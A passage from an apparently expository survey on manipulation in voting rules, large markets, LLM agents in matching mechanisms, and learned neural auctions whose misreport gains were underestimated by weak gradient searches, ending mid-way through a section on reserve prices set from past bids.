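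Being able to change the winner does not by itself let a voter manipulate an election. In a majority vote between A and B, a voter can change the winner from A to B only by switching her vote from A to B, and someone who prefers A has no reason to do that.

Suppose that at some profile one voter can switch the winner between A and B, and another voter can switch it between A and C. If everyone else's ballot stays fixed, the result is a two-voter rule with at least three possible winners, which neither voter controls alone. The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to this rule, so at least one of the profiles that these two voters can produce is manipulable.

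The remaining step is to show that three colours meet in many places. Under a neutral rule every alternative wins equally often, so many lines join A-coloured points to B-coloured points, and many others join C to D. The proof constructs a route from every A–B line to every C–D line, with each step on one of these two boundaries. Each route has to cross from one boundary to the other, and at least three colours meet near the crossing, so each route leads to a manipulable profile. If there are $P$ routes, and at most $R$ of them lead to the same manipulable profile, then at least $P/R$ profiles are manipulable. Most of the proof is about keeping $R$ small.

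### What the bounds are worth in numbers

Take 100 voters, four alternatives and a neutral rule that is 0.1-far from every dictatorship. The bound is

$$\frac{0.1^2}{10^4 \times 100^3 \times 4^{30}} \approx 10^{-30}.$$

Isaksson and colleagues prove a second bound, $\varepsilon^2/(2n^3q^6(q!)^2)$. It shrinks faster than the first as the number of alternatives grows, but it is stronger for up to 19 alternatives. Here it gives about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. A designer would be happy with either figure if it were the actual share of manipulable profiles.

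But both are lower bounds, and the actual share can be much higher. Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first places wins, a single voter can matter only if the top candidates are tied or one vote apart. With 100 voters, four candidates and all rankings equally likely, roughly one in five profiles is manipulable, by a normal approximation. This share falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of voters, so it is about 2% with 10,000 voters.

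Mossel and Rácz's bound for the same case is about $10^{-288}$. This is less than the probability of a single profile, $10^{-138}$, so the original theorem of the 1970s gives a stronger guarantee for an electorate of this size. With four alternatives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the new bound becomes stronger at around 230 voters. Mossel and Rácz state that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

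These theorems are useful because of how their bounds scale. For every rule that stays a fixed distance from the non-manipulable ones, the share of manipulable profiles can fall no faster than a fixed power of $n$ and $q$, so in that sense it is never negligible. No such rule can halve the share with each additional voter, which would make manipulation practically impossible in even a modest electorate.

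These theorems don't show whether manipulable profiles are common or rare in real votes. Real voters don't pick rankings uniformly at random, and small departures from the uniform distribution multiply across voters. If each of 100 voters is half as likely as the uniform model assumes to submit her ranking in a given profile, that profile becomes $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times rarer. If each is twice as likely, it becomes more common by the same factor.

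### The large-market defence

Economists have a different reason for tolerating manipulable rules. In a market with many participants, one person's report barely affects prices or cut-offs, so that person should gain little by misreporting. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish formalized this as a standard called strategy-proofness in the large.

Peysakhovich and Kroer (2019), in *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, state the definition as follows. The other participants' values are independent draws from a distribution $F$, and a function $\sigma$ turns each person's values into a report. The function need not be truthful, but every possible report must have some chance of occurring. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for any such $\sigma$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a market size $\bar n$ beyond which

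$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i} \sim F}\big[\,u_i(r, \sigma(v_{-i})) - u_i(v_i, \sigma(v_{-i}))\,\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every true value } v_i \text{ and every report } r.$$

This resembles Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) but is more robust in one respect, because it also covers cases where others misreport. But it allows a small gain from misreporting and applies only to markets that are large enough.

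Peysakhovich and Kroer apply the definition to a method that business schools use to allocate courses. Every student gets the same budget of artificial money and reports how much she values each course. The mechanism finds prices at which demand equals supply. A student who hides her interest in a popular course can lower its price slightly and have more left to spend. In their model, where the number of courses is fixed and the number of places grows in proportion to the number of students, her expected gain from misreporting is at most of order $1/n$.

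Having many participants does not by itself protect every mechanism from manipulation. If a seller offers thousands of identical items and each winner pays his own bid, a bidder who can predict the lowest winning bid still gains by bidding just above it, as in the earlier first-price example. If all winners instead pay the same price, each bidder has only a small chance of affecting it.

Even in such a uniform-price auction, the gain from misreporting is small only on average. In one example, 1,000 identical items are for sale and all winners pay the lowest winning bid. If 999 rivals bid 12 or more and the rest bid 4 or less, a bidder with value 10 who reports truthfully sets the price, pays 10 and gets no surplus. If he bids just above 4, he still wins and gets a surplus of almost 6. With thousands of independent bidders, a gap that wide between bids almost never occurs. But a participant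 who could create it, say by persuading rivals who would bid between 4 and 12 to stay away, would gain almost 6 in a market of any size.

*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* notes that uniform-price auctions and stable matching mechanisms are strategy-proof in the large but fail a stricter test, which requires the gain from misreporting to be small whatever the others report. Its main objection, described earlier, is that all these standards limit only what each participant could gain alone. Suppose each of 10,000 participants can move a price by 0.01% and gains almost nothing by doing so. If 500 of them misreport in the same direction anyway, the price moves by about 5%, even though the mechanism is still strategy-proof in the large. If many participants follow the same advice or use the same software, their misreports also violate the definition's assumption that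 reports are independent.

### Uniform strategyproofness

The same paper proposes uniform strategyproofness as a remedy. It requires that, in a large enough market, truth-telling be a dominant strategy for all participants at once with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The probability comes from the mechanism's own random draws, and the condition must hold at every profile. An agent who changes which profiles arise therefore can't raise the chance of an opportunity to manipulate above $\varepsilon$, as it could under a guarantee averaged over profiles.

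The mechanism that meets this standard counts how many participants report each possible set of preferences. It replaces these counts with a nearby point on a coarse grid, computes prices from that point, and gives each participant the best bundle for her at those prices. A participant who can't shift the grid point can't affect the prices, so she does best by reporting truthfully. The grid's position is random so that no set of true counts is always close to a grid line.

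In a simplified version, the mechanism rounds each count down to a grid with spacing $\lambda$. Adding one report of a given type changes the rounded count only if the count reaches a grid line, which has probability $1/\lambda$. Removing one report also changes the rounded count with probability $1/\lambda$. With $\tau$ possible types, the chance that anybody can shift the grid point is at most $2\tau/\lambda$.

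A misreport can then succeed with probability at most $2\tau/\lambda$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a participant's expected gain from misreporting is also at most $2\tau/\lambda$. This bound holds at every profile, so it withstands steering and applies even to a participant who knows every other report. The draw must remain secret until all reports are in, because a participant who knew the grid would know when a misreport works.

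This requires a very large market. Even with five goods and one good per person, there are 120 possible rankings. Reducing $2\tau/\lambda$ to 1% requires a spacing of 24,000. Rounding can then drop almost 24,000 participants from each count, or up to 2.9 million in total, and the prices are reliable only if the market is much larger than that. This crude calculation overstates what a careful design would need, but the number of types grows very quickly with the number of goods. Course allocation at a single business school is far smaller than the markets the definition is meant for.

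### Rules that are hard to manipulate

A designer might also accept that manipulable profiles are common and rely on manipulations being hard to find. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick constructed a voting rule for which finding a profitable misreport is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in the size of the election, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, which is used in practice and eliminates the weakest candidates one by one.

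NP-hardness describes the manipulator's worst case. If a voting rule is NP-hard to manipulate, any efficient algorithm will fail on some elections, but the designer needs manipulation to be hard in most of them. Such a rule could still be easy to manipulate in 99 elections out of 100.

Isaksson and colleagues consider a manipulation in which a randomly chosen voter randomly shuffles four neighbouring alternatives in her ranking. If the profile is random too, the change benefits her with probability at least $\varepsilon^2/(10^9 n^4 q^{34})$. This probability shrinks only polynomially, so the expected number of tries grows only polynomially. A voter who can compute the winner for any set of ballots can run these tries on a computer before she votes. They conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely.

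Their bound does not show that the search is quick in practice. For 100 voters, four alternatives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it guarantees success only once in about $3 \times 10^{39}$ tries. Friedgut and colleagues also point out that the successful manipulations might all belong to a few voters. They caution that the theorem covers only neutral rules, but Mossel and Rácz have since removed that restriction.

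Computational hardness doesn't protect elections with few candidates. A voter who knows the other ballots and faces four candidates has only 23 alternatives to her true ranking and can check them all by hand. With ten candidates there are 3.6 million rankings, which a computer can check quickly. Trying every ranking becomes impractical at around twenty candidates, where there are $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, but the manipulator can then use shortcuts that work in most cases. Voters are usually held back by not knowing how the others will vote.

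### Neural networks that learn to vote strategically

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a manipulator can achieve without that knowledge. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically under eight voting rules. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

Holliday and colleagues gave each network its voter's utilities for the candidates and one kind of partial information about the electorate. This might be each candidate's number of first-place votes, or the majority matrix, which records who would win each head-to-head contest but not by how much. The network assigned a probability to every possible ranking, and they submitted the most probable one. During training, they rewarded the network for putting probability on rankings that were optimal given everyone's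 actual ballots.

They measured profit as the gain over sincere voting, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. They also computed the average profit of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always picks the best response. This is the average misreport gain, scaled so that 1 is the most a voter could gain. The networks could not influence which elections they faced, and all other voters were sincere, so the ideal manipulator's average profit was an upper bound on theirs. The experiment shows how close a partly informed agent can get to that bound.

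Holliday and colleagues generated elections in three ways. In the uniform model, each voter's utilities are random and independent. In the Mallows model, the voters' rankings are noisy copies of one common ranking. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and voters prefer candidates closer to them.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|---|
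| Plurality | Most first places | Highly manipulable |
| Borda | Most points, with more points for higher places | Highly manipulable, even by small networks |
| Black's | The candidate who beats every other head-to-head, or the Borda winner if there is none | Shares much of Borda's weakness |
| Instant Runoff | Eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until one has a majority | Little profit, although an ideal manipulator does well |
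| Minimax | The candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | Little profit, and none in the spatial model |
| Split Cycle | Drops the narrowest win in each cycle of head-to-head wins, then picks whoever remains unbeaten | Little profit, and none in the spatial model |
| Nanson | Repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores | Profitable in the uniform and Mallows models, but not in the spatial model |
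| Stable Voting | Chooses among Split Cycle winners by a further head-to-head test | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |

Under the uniform and Mallows models, sufficiently large networks learned to profit from all eight rules using only the majority matrix. Knowing the exact margins helped noticeably only against Borda and Black's. A voter can gain under Borda by moving her favourite's main rival to the bottom of her ballot, which lowers that rival's score, and the majority matrix is usually enough to identify the rival. First-place counts were much less useful, and with six candidates they allowed clear profits only against plurality rule.

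Ranking voting rules by their average misreport gain alone can be misleading, as Instant Runoff shows. An ideal manipulator gains more under it than under Minimax or Split Cycle, because a single ballot can change which candidate drops out early and so alter the rest of the count. But finding that ballot takes detailed knowledge of the other ballots, and the networks captured only a small part of the possible gain. When told only who would win if everybody voted sincerely, they still achieved 30 to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under Instant Runoff. With the same information, their gain under Minimax and Split Cycle was negative or close to zero.

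Manipulating Nanson's rule to elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to manipulate it to advantage with six candidates or fewer. These findings are consistent because the hardness result concerns large numbers of candidates, but for the same reason it doesn't protect a committee choosing among six.

The networks' success also depended on the test distribution. The networks could exploit Nanson's rule in two of the models but not in the third, where even the best networks did worse than a sincere voter. If a rule resists manipulation in the spatial model, that is evidence only about elections of that kind. All of the figures are for one manipulator among sincere voters. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes strategically, and their method becomes infeasible with more than six candidates because it treats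 each possible ranking as a separate answer.

### Language models in matching markets

Other manipulators need no special training. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had large language models (LLMs) submit preference rankings on behalf of job seekers, students and parents. Each market matched five applicants with five places, and the agents knew everyone's preferences and the rules of the mechanism. The researchers ran 3,000 markets per mechanism with two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

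One of the mechanisms was the Boston mechanism, which Boston used to assign students to public schools. Every student applies to her first choice, and each school permanently accepts the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, if it still has room. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Ana and Ben both rank X first and Y second, Cleo ranks Y first, and Ana has the highest priority at X. If everyone is truthful, Ana gets X and Cleo gets Y in the first round, so Ben ends up at Z. If Ben lists Y first instead, he gets it, because he has priority over Cleo there.

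Under deferred acceptance, by contrast, schools hold applicants only provisionally. Cleo would lose her place at Y when Ben applied in the second round, so he gets Y by telling the truth. This mechanism is DSIC for the applicants. A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) identifies applicants who held a place for a while, caused someone else's rejection, and then lost the place themselves. It cancels their applications to those schools and runs the procedure again. Applicants often do better under EADA, but they can manipulate it at some profiles.

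The agents almost always reported truthfully under deferred acceptance. At the two profiles where EADA is manipulable, they did so 95% of the time under deferred acceptance and 87% under EADA. People in an earlier experiment did so about 55% and 70% of the time, respectively. The agents reported truthfully 99 to 100% of the time under random serial dictatorship, where applicants choose in a random order, but far less often under the Boston mechanism.

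Hoshino and colleagues then examined whether misreporting helped the agents who did it. Under the Boston mechanism, agents who misreported usually got a better partner than they would have if everyone had been truthful. Under EADA, few did better by this measure and many did worse, even at profiles where a profitable misreport existed. This comparison does not exactly measure the misreport gain, because an agent's result also depended on what the other agents did. An agent might have done well because a rival's misreport backfired.

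The contrast fits the earlier distinction between a profile that contains an exploit and an agent that can find it. Under the Boston mechanism, an agent can work out Ben's misreport by looking one step ahead. EADA runs the procedure several times, so an agent must simulate every run to know what a misreport will do. But the contrast is weak evidence that EADA is safe from capable agents. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off, each agent submitted only one ranking, and none could practise or test its report in a simulator. With five places there are 120 complete rankings, so a short program could try them all.

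Formal incentives did not fully predict the agents' behaviour either. Top trading cycles, a mechanism in which applicants swap priorities, is DSIC. Yet Gemini typically told the truth only 70 to 90% of the time under it, less often than under EADA. GPT misreported more when the task was about jobs than when it was about schools, although the markets were identical. Some agents named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, without any hint in the instructions. Some of the truth-telling may therefore come from textbook knowledge in the training data rather than from working out the incentives, and it might not carry over to an unfamiliar mechanism.

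The unsuccessful misreports still did harm. At two of the profiles, truthful reports would have given an efficient and stable match under EADA and top trading cycles. Because some agents misreported, both mechanisms produced efficient matches less often than deferred acceptance did. A bound on the average gain from misreporting does not limit the damage from agents who try to manipulate and fail.

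## Learned auctions that pass a weak test

Researchers have trained neural networks to act as auctions because good auctions for several items are hard to find by theory. Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising DSIC auction for a single item in 1981, but nobody knows the best one for two bidders and two items. A trained network is rarely DSIC, so its designers use a numerical search to estimate how much bidders could gain by misreporting. Several published estimates were far too low.

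### How RegretNet learns an auction

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced RegretNet, which most later models build on. It has two neural networks, which both take every bidder's reported value for every item as input. The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, with a dummy bidder representing the chance that the item stays unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of what he gets. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than his allocation is worth to him on average.

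Suppose a bidder values two items at 0.8 and 0.4, and a truthful report gets him the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. This allocation is worth 0.5 to him. If the auction charges 0.6 of the allocation's reported value, he pays 0.3 and gains 0.2. If he halved both reports and the networks' outputs stayed the same, he would pay only 0.15 and gain 0.35. Training has to make the networks respond to lower reports by reducing his chances of getting the items or raising the fraction charged, enough to cancel this saving.

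Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of 128 profiles from a training set of 640,000, all drawn from the assumed distribution of values.
2. For each bidder at each profile, search for a profitable misreport by gradient ascent, taking 25 small steps from some false report.
3. Compute the revenue from truthful reports, and the average gain $\hat g_i$ that the misreports would bring each bidder $i$.
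4. Adjust both networks slightly to reduce

$$-\,\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \hat g_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat g_i\Big)^2.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set the penalty on misreport gains. The algorithm raises $\lambda_i$ while bidder $i$ can still gain by misreporting, so early training favours revenue and later training favours truthfulness.

Dütting and colleagues then tested the finished auction on 10,000 new profiles with a more thorough search for profitable misreports. For each bidder and profile, the search started from 1,000 random points, took 2,000 steps from each, and kept the best result. With one bidder and two items, the average gain from misreporting was below 0.001 and the revenue was 0.554. The best DSIC auction earns 0.550, and RegretNet can exceed that only because bidders can still gain slightly by misreporting.

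If every profile can occur, an average gain of exactly zero is equivalent to DSIC, so an average seems a reasonable target. But a small nonzero average is not equivalent to DSIC, because it may hide a few large gains. The published figure shows only that one particular search found a small average gain under the training distribution.

### The same auctions under other searches

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-measured RegretNet and three of its successors. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) introduced ALGnet, which replaces the search for profitable misreports during training with a second network that learns to predict them. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which is built from attention layers, the component behind modern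 language models. Its designer sets a budget for the total gain from misreporting, as a share of revenue. The third successor, CITransNet, uses public information about the bidders and items in addition to the bids.

All four papers tested their auctions by gradient ascent, but with very different settings. $L$ is the number of random starts, $R$ is the number of steps from each start, and the learning rate scales the size of each step.

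| Model | $L$ | $R$ | Learning rate | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,000,000 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 20,000 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

You et al. tested three of the models with each other's settings on auctions with 3 bidders and 10 items, where every value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They left out CITransNet because it uses a different distribution of values. The table gives the average misreport gain in thousandths.

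| Test settings | Gain in RegretNet | Gain in ALGnet | Gain in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

This kind of search never overestimates how much a bidder could gain, because the bidder could have obtained every gain it finds. The largest figure in each column is therefore the closest to the truth. For RegretFormer, the largest figure is 28 times the one from the model's own test.

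No setting is best for all three models. ALGnet's settings find the largest gain for a bidder against RegretFormer but the smallest against the other two. RegretNet's settings use 22 times as many steps as ALGnet's and still miss most of what a bidder could gain against RegretFormer. You et al. attribute the difference to ALGnet's smaller learning rate. Large steps can jump over a narrow peak in the payoff, though a search that takes small steps may end before it reaches one.

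ALGnet seems to have the second problem. With 300 starts, raising the number of steps $R$ from 100 to 2,000 increased its measured gain from 0.14 to 4.67 thousandths. The gain levelled off after about 1,000 steps, and ALGnet's usual 300 steps found only a third of it. At a learning rate of 0.001, and with a payoff that rises one for one with the report, 100 steps move a report by only 0.1. Raising the number of starts from 300 to 1,000 had much less effect, increasing the measured gain from 4.67 to 4.78 thousandths.

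Thorough tests are slow. With 5 bidders and 10 items, a 3-hour test found an average gain from manipulation of 0.00015, and a 217-hour test found 0.00524, about 35 times as much.

### Why an earlier check found nothing

RegretFormer raised more revenue than its rivals at similar measured gains from misreporting. Ivanov and colleagues had already considered that the search for misreports might have worked less well on RegretFormer, so they searched for misreports against one network and tried them on another. If misreports found against RegretNet had earned bidders more on RegretFormer than those found against RegretFormer itself, the published gain would have been too low.

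With 3 bidders and 10 items, misreports found by searching RegretNet gained bidders 1.78 thousandths against RegretFormer, while those found by searching RegretFormer itself gained 2.22. Ivanov and colleagues also trained a RegretNet to imitate RegretFormer and searched the copy. The resulting misreports gained 2.58 thousandths against the original, about the same as the 2.38 from searching the original directly. They concluded that they had no evidence that direct search underestimated the gains from misreporting.

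A check like this can expose a bad estimate, as it did for another model, EquivariantNet, when one network had to handle auctions of several sizes. But passing it proves little, because the best lie against one network depends on how that network responds and may be useless against another. All of the searches also used the same method, with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so they could easily miss the same lies. Each search gives a lower bound on the true gain, and the largest of these is still only a lower bound. You et al. therefore call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

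The two papers may not have measured the same trained network. You et al. worked from the official code. Their starting figure of 5.17 thousandths was higher than the 1.79 that Ivanov et al. published, but this difference is small compared with 144.

### A cheaper and stronger search

Trying every possible misreport is hopeless for ten items. With 1,000 possible bids per item, each bidder has $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ reports to try at every profile. You and colleagues instead change the bid on one item at a time and keep the others truthful, which leaves only $10 \times 1000 = 10{,}000$ reports. Let $g_{i,j}(v)$ be the most that bidder $i$ can gain by misreporting item $j$ alone. Then

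$$g_i(v) \ge \max_j\, g_{i,j}(v),$$

because a lie about one item is also one of the lies that $g_i(v)$ allows. The calculation uses no gradients, so it has no learning rate to get wrong. For ALGnet with 3 bidders and 10 items, it took about five minutes and gave an average of 2.17 thousandths. ALGnet's own test had reported 1.56, so it had missed even lies about a single item.

The bound is weak when a bidder gains only by misreporting several items together. If misreporting either of two items alone gains nothing, but misreporting both gains 0.5, the bound is zero. You et al. also add up the gains from misreporting each item separately, which gives 6.28 thousandths for the same auction. This sum is a rough estimate that can be too high or too low, and it is also zero in the two-item example.

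The one-item lies are more useful as starting points for gradient ascent. Ten items give 11 starts. One combines the best lies for all the items, and each of the others uses the best lie for a single item. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues added 240 more starts, some random and some close to the truthful report or to the combined lie. On ALGnet with 2 bidders and 2 items, they could also try every report on the grid. This exhaustive search found 0.72 thousandths in 25.5 hours, and the guided search found 0.71 thousandths in 90 seconds. With 5 bidders and 10 items, the guided search matched the result of the 217-hour test in 1.2 hours.

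| Model | Bidders × items | Gain in its own test (thousandths) | Gain in the guided search (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 × 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| RegretNet | 5 × 10 | 4.72 | 5.25 |
| ALGnet | 3 × 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| CITransNet | 3 × 10 | 0.24 | 4.82 |
| RegretFormer | 2 × 2 | 0.59 | 21.65 |
| RegretFormer | 2 × 5 | 1.54 | 42.55 |
| RegretFormer | 3 × 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 |

The figures for RegretNet, which had by far the most thorough test, are almost unchanged. RegretFormer's largest figure rises about 71-fold and may still be too low, since nobody can check it exhaustively.

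RegretFormer's budget for misreport gains also controlled much less than it appeared to. With 2 bidders and 2 items, You and colleagues compared budgets of 0.1% and 0.01% of revenue. Under the tighter budget, the gain in RegretFormer's own test fell from 0.59 to 0.04 thousandths, but the gain in the guided search fell only from 21.65 to 18.31 thousandths. Revenue fell by about 4%. This is probably because training penalises only the misreports its search finds. The network can reduce the penalty by removing an exploit or by changing so that the search misses it.

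### The average and the worst profile

A perfect search would correct the estimate of the average gain, but individual profiles could still allow much larger ones. Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano, in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions* (2024), tested RegretNet models on 10,000 random auctions each. With 2 bidders and 3 items, the average gain was 0.011 and the largest was 0.164. With 3 bidders and 5 items, the average was 0.023 and the largest was 0.121. The largest gain kept growing as they tested more auctions, so 10,000 draws don't reveal the maximum.

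In the first of these auctions, a bidder who could always bring about the worst of the 10,000 profiles would gain 15 times the average. If he had less control, the density ratio would limit his gain.

Rivals who misreport can also change the profiles. Curry, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, argue that a low average covers this case, because any false bid by a rival could also have been the truthful bid of someone with other values. That argument works for a bound that holds at every profile, but not for an average, because lying rivals change how often each combination of bids comes up. Suppose a bidder faces two rivals in an auction for ten items, and both rivals halve all their bids, so that all 20 are below 0.5. Truthful rivals with values uniform between 0 and 1 produce such a combination about once in a million auctions, so a test on 10,000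 profiles would probably contain no example of it.

### Bounds, certificates and an acceptance rule

Dütting and colleagues prove a bound on how much the average over a sample of profiles can differ from the average over the whole distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $N$ profiles,

$$\text{true average gain} \le \text{sample average gain} + 2\Delta_N + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

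where $C$ is a constant and $\Delta_N$ grows with the size of the networks and shrinks with the sample. The bound covers only the distribution that produced the sample. It also assumes that the sample average uses the best misreport at each profile. If a weak search supplies that number, the inequality can fail, and a larger sample does not repair it.

Balcan and colleagues address that problem for several auctions with hand-written rules, including first-price auctions. They compute average gains from misreporting on a finite grid of true values and reports, and prove that larger gains off the grid can't be much larger. A bidder's payoff can jump when his bid passes a rival's, so a report between two grid points might do much better than either. But moving a report to a nearby grid point changes who wins only in samples where a rival's bid lies in between, and there are few such samples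 if rivals' values are spread out enough.

The error in their estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In a first-price auction for one item, the error bound also grows in proportion to the number of bidders. When bidders compete for $m$ identical units, it grows with $m^2$ as well.

Their estimate measures how far an auction is from Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), while RegretNet's figure is the average gain from misreporting, so their estimate better suits a bidder who must bid without seeing the other bids. The version that assumes independent values gives a bound that holds for every true value the bidder might have, but only when rivals' values follow the sampled distribution.

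Curry and colleagues replace gradient ascent with an exact method. Many neural networks use units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. An integer program can represent each unit with a variable that marks which side of the threshold the unit's input is on. A solver can then find the best misreport at a given profile and prove that no other does better. For this to work, Curry and colleagues had to replace the curved functions in RegretNet's outputs with ones made of straight pieces.

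Gradient ascent found only 53 to 84% of the certified average gain in the two-item auctions. The two averages come from different random profiles, so part of the difference may be chance. Most certified gains were small, but at a few profiles they were around 0.1.

Each certificate covers every misreport by one bidder at one profile. It does not cover profiles the solver has not checked, so an average of certificates is still an average over the distribution. To bound the gain at every profile, the solver would have to solve a much larger problem, searching over all true values as well as all bids. With 2 bidders and 3 items, the existing version already takes 161 seconds per certificate on average, so 10,000 certificates would take almost 19 days. The modified networks also had larger misreport gains than the original RegretNet.

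Lotan and colleagues leave the trained auction as it is and refuse to run it when it looks too easy to manipulate. They train another network to predict the largest misreport gain from the bids. They then compare its predictions with the actual gains in a calibration set of auctions where the true values are known, and find a margin $q$ such that the actual gain exceeds the prediction by more than $q$ in only about 1% of cases. If the seller wants to cap the gain at $\ell$, the rule accepts an auction only when

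$$\text{predicted gain} + q \le \ell.$$

An accepted auction can break the cap only if its actual gain exceeds the prediction by more than $q$. For a new auction from the same distribution, the probability of an excess that large is at most 1%. Poor predictions lead to more rejections, but they don't raise this bound.

With 2 bidders, 3 items and a cap of 0.035, the rule accepted 94% of auctions. The largest gain among these was 0.032, compared with 0.164 without the rule, and revenue fell only from 1.41 to 1.38. This is a much better guarantee than a low average because it limits how often a large gain occurs.

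The rule still covers only auctions from the calibration distribution. Lotan and colleagues assume that the calibration auctions and new ones are independent draws of both bids and values from one distribution, and they name this as a limitation. If bidders learn to produce situations that the predictor underestimates, the 1% figure no longer applies. The rule also treats the gains in the calibration set as known. If a weak search supplied them, the rule limits only the gains that search can find.

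Another problem is that the cap applies only to the original auction, not to the auction and the rule together. Suppose the seller keeps the items when the rule rejects an auction, so a bidder whose truthful report leads to a rejection gets nothing. If a slightly different report lowers the predicted gain enough for the rule to accept the auction, he gains his whole surplus from it, which may be far more than $\ell$.

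### What the extra revenue is worth

Designers tolerate misreport gains because they hope to earn more than a DSIC auction would. Rahme and colleagues use a known theorem to compare the two. If an auction with a single bidder has revenue $P$ and average misreport gain $G$, someone can convert it into a DSIC auction with revenue

$$\big(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{G}\big)^2.$$

The square root makes small gains expensive. With a revenue of 1 and an average gain of 0.001, the converted auction earns only 0.938.

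This can reverse the ranking of two models. With one bidder and two items, You et al. measured revenue of 0.575 for RegretFormer and 0.553 for RegretNet. Using the gains from the guided search, the formula gives 0.514 for RegretFormer and 0.531 for RegretNet. Whether the formula also holds for several bidders is an open problem. If it did, RegretFormer's revenue of 6.18 with 3 bidders and 10 items would convert to at most 3.5, which is less than the 5.31 earned by selling each item separately in Myerson's DSIC auction.

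Lotan and colleagues put the cost of requiring exact DSIC much higher, at about 45% of revenue for 2 bidders and 2 items. But their comparison lists revenue of only 0.42 for selling the items separately in Myerson's auction, while Curry and colleagues and Ivanov and colleagues both give 0.833. With uniform values, a single item earns 0.42, so the comparison probably mixes revenue per item with total revenue. Their accepted auctions earn 0.92, about 10% more than 0.833. Dütting and colleagues found an even smaller difference, with 0.878 for RegretNet and 0.862 for the best DSIC auction they compared it with.

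All of these revenue figures assume that bidders tell the truth. RegretFormer's 6.18, for example, assumes they do so even where the guided search found that they could gain by lying.

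## Auctions that set prices from past bids

In a second-price auction, no bidder can gain by misreporting his value, whatever the others bid. This guarantee covers only a single auction. If a seller runs the auction every day and uses earlier bids to set later prices, a bidder may profit from bidding below his value today because he will pay less tomorrow.

### Why the seller looks at past bids

A seller can often earn more by setting a reserve price, the lowest bid she will accept. The auction remains DSIC because a fixed reserve acts like one more rival bid. The best reserve depends on how much bidders are likely to value the item. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a bidder's value is below $r$. A lone truthful bidder buys with probability $1-F(r)$, so the seller earns $r(1-F(r))$ on average. The reserve that maximises this product is called the monopoly price. It is 50 if values are uniform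 between 0 and 100, but only 5 if they are uniform between 0 and 10, in which case a reserve of 50 would never sell the item. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, a reserve of 1/2 raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, the most any DSIC auction can earn from them.

The seller rarely knows $F$, so she has to estimate it. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2015) describes a standard model in which she observes independent samples of bidders' true values, commits to a DSIC auction, and earns revenue on a fresh draw from the same distribution. The simplest method is to pick the reserve that would have earned the most on the sample. In a large field experiment at Yahoo, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz tried reserves estimated from past bids, and search advertising revenue rose significantly (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated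 Auctions*, 2014).

In practice the samples are bids, which are usually treated as values because the auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). In *Learning in repeated auctions*, Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021) explain that this reasoning holds for a private buyer on eBay, who takes part in few auctions and has little interest in the prices of later ones. Online advertising is different because a handful of companies bid on behalf of many advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day. The seller uses the distribution of such a company's bids to compute its future reserve price, so the company can steer that price without breaking any rule of the auction.

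### A lone bidder with a learned reserve

Suppose a single bidder's values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller sets the reserve from a long record of his bids. If he bids truthfully, she maximises $r(1-r)$ and sets a reserve of 1/2. He buys half the time, and his average surplus is

$$\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(v-\tfrac12\right)dv=\tfrac18.$$

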